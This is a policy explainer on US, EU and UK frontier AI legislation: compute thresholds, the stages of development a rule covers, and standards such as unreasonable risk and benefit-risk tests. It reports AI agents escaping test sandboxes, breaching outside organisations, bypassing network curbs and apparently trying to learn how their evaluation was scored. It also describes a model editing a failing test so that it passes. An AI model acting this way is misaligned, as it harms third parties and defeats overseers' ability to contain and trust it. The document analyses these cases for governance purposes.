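# Alignment Prerequisites and Accountability Rules for AI Developers

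## What these rules would require and where the law stands

An alignment prerequisite is a legal condition on an AI model's behavior or dispositions that the developer must meet before training the model further, using it internally or releasing it. An accountability duty requires the developer to document its work, disclose it, submit to checks, report incidents or answer for harm. Legislators in the United States and Europe have argued for several years over how much of each to impose on the few companies that build the most capable systems. So far they have mostly enacted accountability duties, while prerequisites remain proposals in bills and recommendations. China, however, already requires some public AI services to pass tests before launch.

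Most of the American texts target catastrophic risk from frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois, California and New York define catastrophic risk in virtually the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, for instance in research and testing, and it matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access.

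### Alignment, capability and safety

ITPro explains alignment as "whether AI does as it should" in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A fuller definition is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and keeps to the limits set by its developer, its users and the law, including when nobody is watching.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to make a failing software test pass. The model can repair the bug or edit the test so that it no longer catches the bug. Capability is the ability to do either, while alignment concerns which one the model does and whether it would do the same if nobody were going to read the changes. More capability does not bring more alignment, because a better coder finds more ways to fake the repair as well as to make it.

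Safety is broader than alignment. It concerns how likely a model is to do harm in a given setting, and much of that depends on things outside the model: who can use it, what systems it can reach, how well the company guards its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and whether anyone would notice trouble in time. A badly aligned model may be safe enough on a sealed computer, while a well-aligned one may be unsafe if thieves copy its weights and retrain them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking skill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The incident involved capability (the agent's hacking skill), a failure of alignment (it went outside the test's bounds) and a failure of safety engineering (the test was poorly contained).

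The state laws mix these questions too. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the routes to catastrophe that Illinois law covers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits unsupervised; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Whether a model helps with weapons depends mostly on its capability and on who is asking. Escape from control is the route closest to alignment. A law can therefore cover alignment without using the word, and a developer can meet part of the same law with evidence that has little to do with alignment, such as evidence that the model lacks the biological knowledge to be of use to an attacker.

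### Why a developer cannot read off a model's goals

A reviewer can find out why an ordinary program does something by looking for the line of code responsible, but a language model has no such line. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of weights until the model's outputs score well. The company can print every weight, but none is labeled with the model's goals.

Knowing what the training rewarded is not enough to know what goal a model has learned, because training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. In the earlier example of the failing test, one model may have learned to give programmers working code, and another to make the checker report success. As long as the checker is hard to fool, they act alike and earn the same score. They behave differently only where cheating works, and the training may not have included such a situation.

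Asking a model about its aims helps little, because its answer is also a product of its training. A company's published account of how its model should behave describes what the company intended, and the model may not match it. Interpretability researchers, who study the activity inside these networks, can identify patterns that track particular concepts and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering them, but nobody can yet derive a full list of a model's aims this way. The remaining option is to test behaviour, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently.

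Evaluators gather several kinds of indirect evidence, largely because no one can simply open a model and look up its goals. ITPro describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside evaluators. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI offers saved intermediate versions of its models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its engineers for this work.

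No existing method can supply strict proof of alignment, so a law that required it could not be met. A legislature can instead ask for test results, access for outsiders, and a reasoned argument that the remaining doubt is tolerable for a stated use.

### Four kinds of rule

Disclosure is the lightest demand. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and issue public transparency reports on their models, according to The Paypers (2026). A safety framework, also called a frontier AI framework, is the developer's own written set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Disclosure is an accountability duty even in Illinois, where large developers must file a transparency report before they deploy a new model, because release depends on filing the report and not on its contents. A company could report poor test results and release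 the model the same day without breaking the disclosure rule.

A law can also require a company to follow its own framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release any model with a certain hacking ability until specified safeguards are in place. Under such a law, breaking that commitment would be an offence. Illinois goes furthest on this, requiring a yearly audit in which an outsider checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. An adequacy assessment would be harder, because the assessor would have to judge whether the framework is any good. Requiring a company to follow its framework is also an accountability duty. It starts to work like a prerequisite when the framework contains a condition for release, but the company wrote that condition and can change it.

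A true prerequisite requires a developer to meet someone else's standard before it proceeds. The clearest American example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Besides permanently banning artificial superintelligence, the bill would require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). Whether that approval is an alignment prerequisite depends on what the government tests. A standard for protecting model weights from theft would be a prerequisite, but not an alignment prerequisite, because it wouldn't test how the model behaves.

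Liability is an accountability duty that makes a company answer for harm after it happens. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Liability can also change what a company does before release if the company expects to lose in court and owe large damages.

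A power to stop a model differs from a prerequisite such as an approval rule because it lets the developer release the model unless the government acts. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under an approval rule, the model would stay inside the company until the government approved it.

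### How the law got here

- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have given the largest developers outside auditors, a mandatory "kill switch" and clearer liability for harm, on the ground that it could curtail innovation, as CalMatters recalls in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.
- **August 2025:** The EU's AI Act began to apply to providers of general-purpose models, who must document their models and, for the most capable ones, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.
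- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and which, according to the Governor of California (2025), also protects whistleblowers and carries a civil penalty.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which legislators overhauled in 2026 and which now closely resembles SB 53.
- **June 2026:** The Illinois legislature sent the governor SB 315, which became the third state law on the same template and the only one of the three to require independent audits.
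- **July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill for model cards (standard descriptions of a model), risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- **By September 2026:** Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk.
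- **November 2026:** A California report recommended standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors, according to the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

SB 1047 came first and would have required more than anything an American state has enacted since. Its prerequisite was that a developer could not release a covered model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer would have made that judgment itself, without agency approval but with a yearly outside audit, which was to begin in 2026 according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. SB 53 was the compromise after Newsom's veto, and CalMatters describes it as requiring transparency instead of imposing regulatory control. The November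 recommendations bring back much of what Newsom rejected two years earlier.

People who want binding standards argue that disclosure leaves the important choice with the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, enforceable standards set by government rather than companies, along with independent audits. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that strict rules on large developers might curtail innovation that serves the public. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the dispute was over how much it should require in advance.

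### Status in early December 2026

The table shows the state of the law on 2 December 2026. None of the laws in it requires proof that a model is aligned before it can be released.

| Rule | Status | Disclosure | Outside audit | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Dead since the 2024 veto | Yes | Yes, yearly | No, but no release at unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties apply since August 2025 | Yes, partly public | No general duty | No |
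| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Yes | Yes, yearly | No |
| California SB 813 | Law; state agencies preparing to apply it | Not its subject | Voluntary | No |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, under revision | Yes | Yes | No |
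| US Senate draft | Apparently never introduced | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Not reported | No, but a power to block |
| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Monitoring by a new department | Government inspection | Yes |
| California's November recommendations | No legal force; bills in draft | Yes | Yes | No approval step in the governor's summary |

SB 813 creates a class of qualified assessors, but CalMatters notes that neither it nor its companion law on a registry of auditors requires any company to use them. The November recommendations would add that requirement.

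The rules need legislation first, and California's legislative calendar leaves little time for it before January. All bills from the old session died on 30 November. The legislative expert Chris Micheli explains in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new Legislature meets on 7 December for an organizing session of about two hours, then recesses until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers have drafted bills from the recommendations, and that Newsom plans an executive order for the same week so that agencies can start preparing for laws that have not yet passed. A special session would let new laws take effect at once, but the decision to call one will more likely fall to Becerra than to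 Newsom, and Becerra has said he intends to move quickly.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act has stalled in Congress. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She released an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

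The main change in Trahan's version of the bill is that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The bill as introduced would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would conflict with California's November plans. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own only if the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

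Bills that the present Congress doesn't pass will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes with Democrats in control of both chambers. Obernolte still hopes to get a summer AI bill he co-wrote through the House before then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian daily Vedomosti. That bill would fund a federal center for AI standards and testing at $100 million a year. It may well be a different bill from the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors announced no such center.

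The Senate has made less progress. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes a draft on catastrophic risk to Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Reports from September appear to describe the same negotiations. Senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and nothing published since suggests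 that anyone introduced the text. By November Cruz was expressing hope for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Britain is at an earlier stage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps that include most of the issues disputed in the American bills: statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, incident reporting, a power to stop, and liability. It also lists controls on training and internal deployment, which take place well before a model reaches the public.

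## Which developers and which moments a rule covers

A frontier AI law imposes a duty on a company only if the company meets the law's size thresholds and its work has reached a stage the law covers. American legislators have settled on fairly similar tests of size but agree less about which stages to cover. That disagreement matters because the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training.

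### Counting operations and dollars

The three state laws and the federal FRONTIER Act all start with computing power. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). A cluster of 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach that threshold in a little over three months. A developer can calculate a run's total before it begins, when there is no model to test. The EU's AI Act, as enacted, presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold.

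The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts later training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the compute threshold, although neither stage would on its own.

A frontier developer's duties then depend on its finances. The state laws put their heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal bill uses both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each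 new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need a published framework and a yearly compliance audit, while very large ones would need an adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) at least every six months.

The biggest companies meet all of these tests. Three invented firms show who doesn't.

| Invented firm | Operations, best model | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
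|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10^26 | None | $15 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million, earned evenly | $2 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Large |
| Cedar | 7 × 10^25 | $9 billion | $12 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

Alder is a laboratory funded by investors. It has spent more than enough to count as very large, but because it has no sales, it would not need a framework, an audit or an IVO. If it never released a model, its only safety duty under the federal bill would be to report incidents. The bill counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so the same laboratory inside a big technology group would probably need all three. If Alder began selling $500 million a month, it would pass the $5 billion threshold in the eleventh month and then have at least another 90 days to hire an IVO.

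Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He wants a company to count as a very large developer if it meets either the revenue or the spending condition. That would cover Alder, but also a carmaker with $100 billion in sales that had trained one frontier model for a few hundred million dollars. A spending test alone would distinguish better between these two companies, and a company that can spend $15 billion on AI can afford an assessor.

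Cedar escapes for a different reason. Its more efficient training method lets it match Alder's model with less than a fifth of the computation. The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute threshold but never lower it. Yet the bill also directs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, allowing for advances in algorithms. If those advances make smaller training runs dangerous, the Under Secretary would need to lower the threshold to meet the bill's criteria, but could not.

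King would let the threshold move both ways. He thinks it would be even better if a model could also qualify through high scores on demanding benchmarks that the Commerce Department would choose and update. That would cover Cedar, but only after it had trained the model, because benchmarks can't be run before then. A benchmark trigger therefore suits duties that apply before internal use or release, while a duty that applies before training still needs a compute estimate. The one-way rule has the advantage of assuring small companies that an official couldn't bring them in by regulation, but Congress could protect them with a spending floor and still let the compute threshold fall.

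### From the first training run to the latest update

A duty can apply before training, during training, before or during internal use, at release, or after a later modification. The table compares California's law with the federal bill and with the recommendations California published in November. New York and Illinois broadly follow the California template.

| Moment | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | California's November recommendations |
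|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No separate duty | Large developers need a disclosure statement on file | Baseline standards set by the state |
| During training | No separate duty | Ongoing outside assessment of very large developers | Independent testing; possible cap on AI-led development |
| Internal use | Large developers send the state summaries of risk assessments | Similar summaries, normally every three months; outside assessment of very large developers | Part of the testing during development |
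| Release | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Independent testing and verification |
| Substantial modification | New public report | New public report; possible extra assessment | Ongoing outside assessment |

**Before training.** SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required the most at this stage. According to the California Legislature's digest, before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The state laws enacted since then have no equivalent. OpenAI has proposed that developers prepare safety cases before training. The federal bill would prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. The statement covers only the company's name, addresses,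 owners and contacts, so a developer could file it without considering the model's safety.

**Internal use.** If a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, SB 53 lets it send summaries to the state confidentially, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* digest. The FRONTIER Act would also make a large developer explain in its framework how it uses risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally. In both cases the developer decides, and the government may receive a periodic summary only after internal use has begun.

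In a letter to the British prime minister dated 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, according to the business site Inc. Russia (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment when a developer starts training a new frontier model and another when it starts using the model internally. Such a law would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, which gives the company a commercial reason to prefer it to a voluntary promise.

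**Release.** The federal bill treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes giving a dozen customers early access for their own work. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, such as lending it to an outside tester, doesn't count. The developer must publish its report before or at deployment. For a confidential deployment made for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish later.

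The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples are new features, new fine-tuning options for customers, and release of the weights. The definition is partly circular, because someone must judge whether a change calls for an assessment before knowing whether it counts. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, which should cover retraining because the definition handles it badly. Suppose a developer gives a released model another round of reinforcement learning and offers it to the same customers with the same features. The model's dispositions may have changed a good deal, but the way the developer deploys it has not. Unless the developer treats the result as a new model, it could argue that it does not have to file a new report.

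Releasing a model's weights also lets other people change it after the developer has finished its checks. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune away a trained refusal with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. It isn't clear whether this person becomes a frontier developer. The bill's definition of a frontier model adds the original run to later fine-tuning, which suggests yes, but its definition of a developer covers whoever trained the model with that much computation, which suggests no. On the second reading, nobody owes a report on the altered version. The original developer can't recall it either. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), California's November report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Tests before an open-weight release therefore have to include versions that the testers have deliberately fine-tuned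 to misbehave, as well as the version that careful users will run.

### What a release rule would have missed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the kind of company that every size test covers, so their incidents isolate the question of timing.

AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during OpenAI's test of hacking skill. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. It concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

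On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In the third case, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the network restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to the company's account in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

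A rule triggered only by release would not have covered any of this activity. It might have helped indirectly where a company had already released the model, because an assessment made for the release could have revealed the same tendency. But reporting on a release doesn't require anyone to check the network around a later test. Anthropic's internal model had not been released, so the rule would not have required a report on it.

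A rule on internal use would probably have covered the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. But a company could argue that testing a model is part of developing it, not internal use, since the FRONTIER Act doesn't list internal use among its definitions and in places names it separately from development. The September incident is even harder to call internal use, so a rule would need to cover training explicitly to be sure of including it.

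An earlier trigger alone would not have been enough. California's duties on internal use were already in force during all three episodes, and they didn't require the developer to prove that a test was sealed before running it. Those duties also concern only catastrophic risk, so a developer might have foreseen no harm on that scale from a planned hacking test and gone ahead. To prevent a smaller breach, the rule would have to require secure containment for any test of dangerous skills, whatever damage the developer expects.

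### Limits on AI that builds AI

California's November report covers an earlier stage of AI development than any of the enacted laws. It recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. The Governor of California describes the proposed cap on AI-led development as a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Major developers would also have to meet baseline requirements throughout a model's development, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom said in late November that he wants the legislation passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

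These duties would apply to development itself, so a company could have to make a disclosure, or could reach a cap, before releasing or even finishing a model. The reasoning is that a flaw in today's model can carry over into the next if today's model does much of the work of building it. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the AI Security Institute's letter, once AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and errors missed there can affect later models. A check at release would happen only after this development work was done.

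It is hard to define how much AI involvement a rule should cover. According to the figures in the letter, more than 90% of Anthropic's research work already involves substantial help from AI, so a limit on any AI assistance would cover almost all of this work. Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company reported no fully autonomous development of new models, so a limit on only that would cover nothing for now. A useful limit would fall somewhere between these two, and it would have to depend on who chooses the experiments and who reviews the results. Computing power is easier to measure, but the total doesn't show whether the agents were fixing typos or redesigning the training method.

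Amodei instead proposes that after a large jump in capability, a developer should have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make the next generation more capable. The regulator could extend this period. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version, counted from the end of training, for models that set a new high in performance. During that time, it will still use a model for security and safety research once it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally. An inspector can check a date more easily than a degree of automation. The distinction between safety research and capability research will be harder to police, because better tools for finding a model's errors can also help make the next model stronger.

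### The case against early triggers

Delay before training is expensive. If 30,000 chips cost $3 an hour each (an assumed price), leaving them idle costs about $2.2 million a day, or $130 million over 60 days. The real loss may be smaller, since a company can often give the chips other work. Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the protection of its weights. It is continuing small-scale research in the meantime. This suggests that a rich company can bear a delay whose length it chooses, but it is little evidence of whether a smaller laboratory could bear waiting for an understaffed agency. A rule on internal use could also multiply the paperwork, since developers make many experimental versions that they never release, and each could need its own assessment.

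Companies also worry that documents about a model in training could reveal methods that competitors don't have yet. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI help with code accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help other companies. METR could still see that evidence, so the objection applies mainly to publication. SB 53 already exempts internal-use reports from the state's public records law, and the federal bill would limit access to officials who need them. Confidential reports could still leak, and the public would have to rely on officials to notice a problem.

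The strongest objection to an alignment prerequisite is that early rules might stop research before anyone knows whether it is dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that governments that act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It proposes using laws like SB 53 to gather evidence first. Forecasts about AI-led research are uncertain enough to support some caution about early rules. The AI Security Institute concedes that it doesn't know when or by how much development will accelerate, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow it. A ban on training would also deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study.

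Before a training run starts, an inspector can still check whether the network is sealed, whether the weights are secure, whether someone is watching the agents and whether the company can shut the run down. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all involved containment failures, which such an inspection might have caught without predicting what the model would become. Alignment can't be tested that early, because there is no behavior to test until the model is at least partly trained. The earliest practical time to test it is therefore during training, on saved intermediate versions, and preferably before the developer gives the model tools that can reach outside systems.

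## The standard a developer would have to meet

Laws, bills and proposals for frontier AI contain six tests of whether a developer has done enough. They range from requiring a company only to keep its own promises to requiring it to hold the risk of disaster below a numerical limit set by a regulator. The tests also differ on the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about how a model behaves when nobody is watching is often inconclusive, so the burden of proof can determine whether a release goes ahead.

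### Keeping the company's own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). They include the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. This last subject is the closest the section comes to alignment. But the section doesn't set any thresholds or a minimum strength for safeguards. A company could comply by promising to review its test results before every release, without naming any result that would stop a release.

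The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording, starting in 2028. In both states, only the attorney general can sue, and would have to prove the company departed from its framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $3 million after a first violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

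A sensible developer would list every promise in its framework, have someone check each one before a release, and keep the records. Its lawyers would also strike out promises it might not be able to keep. The standard gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a state can easily prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run but would struggle to prove that its safeguards were not "appropriate".

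A company can also change its promise, because both states let a developer modify its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until a certain safeguard is ready. It could delete the promise on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish its reasons on 31 March. A state might argue that the published version still bound the company on 2 March, but neither law settles this or lets an official reject the company's reasons. The FRONTIER Act would keep the 30-day rule but limit how far a company could weaken its framework, because the Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for its contents.

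Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company's commitments can change. The first version, from September 2023, matched capability levels with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its detailed security and alignment plans are now public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than hard commitments.

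The main reason Anthropic gives is competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) adds in a separate post that its thresholds were harder to apply than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. The company also found governments more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards for future models may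 be impossible for one company to build. For example, RAND, a research institute, describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic did build the safeguards that its old policy required at an earlier level. But it revised the policy before reaching the levels where keeping the old promise would have required the greatest sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable. In exchange, the public gets more information through a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, making four in 13 weeks.

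The revision broke no law. Anthropic uses separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53 and similar laws, so California does not enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 would also have let the company make the same change to the framework California does enforce, provided it published its reasons.

### No unreasonable risk

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 set a standard outside the company's control. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The ban also applied to using the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it would have covered much internal use.

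New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. In its original form, the RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required appropriate safeguards against that risk. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Judges have long applied the word "reasonable" in negligence cases, where they ask what a careful person would have done. Under a well-known formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the size of the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the chance of that harm. If a $100 million monitoring system would remove a 1% chance of a $50 billion loss, it saves $500 million on average, and a company that refuses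 to buy it is acting unreasonably.

SB 1047 also listed evidence that a court could weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Following the protocol would have counted in a developer's favor but would not have been enough to prove reasonable care. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that faithfully follows a poor framework does not violate the law.

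Under both texts, the state would still have had to prove in court that the developer had misjudged the risk. That is harder than proving that the developer broke a promise, especially before any harm has happened, when both sides would rely on experts who disagree about test results. A developer would have prepared by studying its competitors' safeguards, adopting the cheap ones, and recording why it rejected the others.

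When New York brought the RAISE Act into line with SB 53 in 2026, it removed the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk. The change helps developers, who can use one framework in all three states and no longer have to guess which risks a court will find unreasonable. But New York lost its power to act against a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it fully.

### Benefits greater than the risk

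The FRONTIER Act sets its own standard for the largest developers, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House text defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

The simplest way to apply the definition is to multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability and compare the result with the benefits. A model with benefits *B* and a probability *p* of causing a loss *L* passes when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which means *p* must be less than *B* ÷ *L*. For a model with $50 billion in benefits, the break-even probability is 5% if the possible loss is $1 trillion and 0.05% if it is $100 trillion.

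The table shows the expected loss from this model under different assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 billion, passes | $1 billion, passes | $10 billion, passes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion, passes | $10 billion, passes | $100 billion, fails |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion, passes | $100 billion, fails | $1 trillion, fails |

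Competent assessors could disagree by this much. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, and Anthropic's experience with biological risk suggests that even expensive studies may not narrow the range in time. The size of the loss depends on how many people die and what value the assessor puts on a life. At $10 million a life, close to the figure U.S. agencies use, $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths and $100 trillion to 10 million. An assessor who considers only the smaller disaster will pass a model that a colleague considering the larger one will fail.

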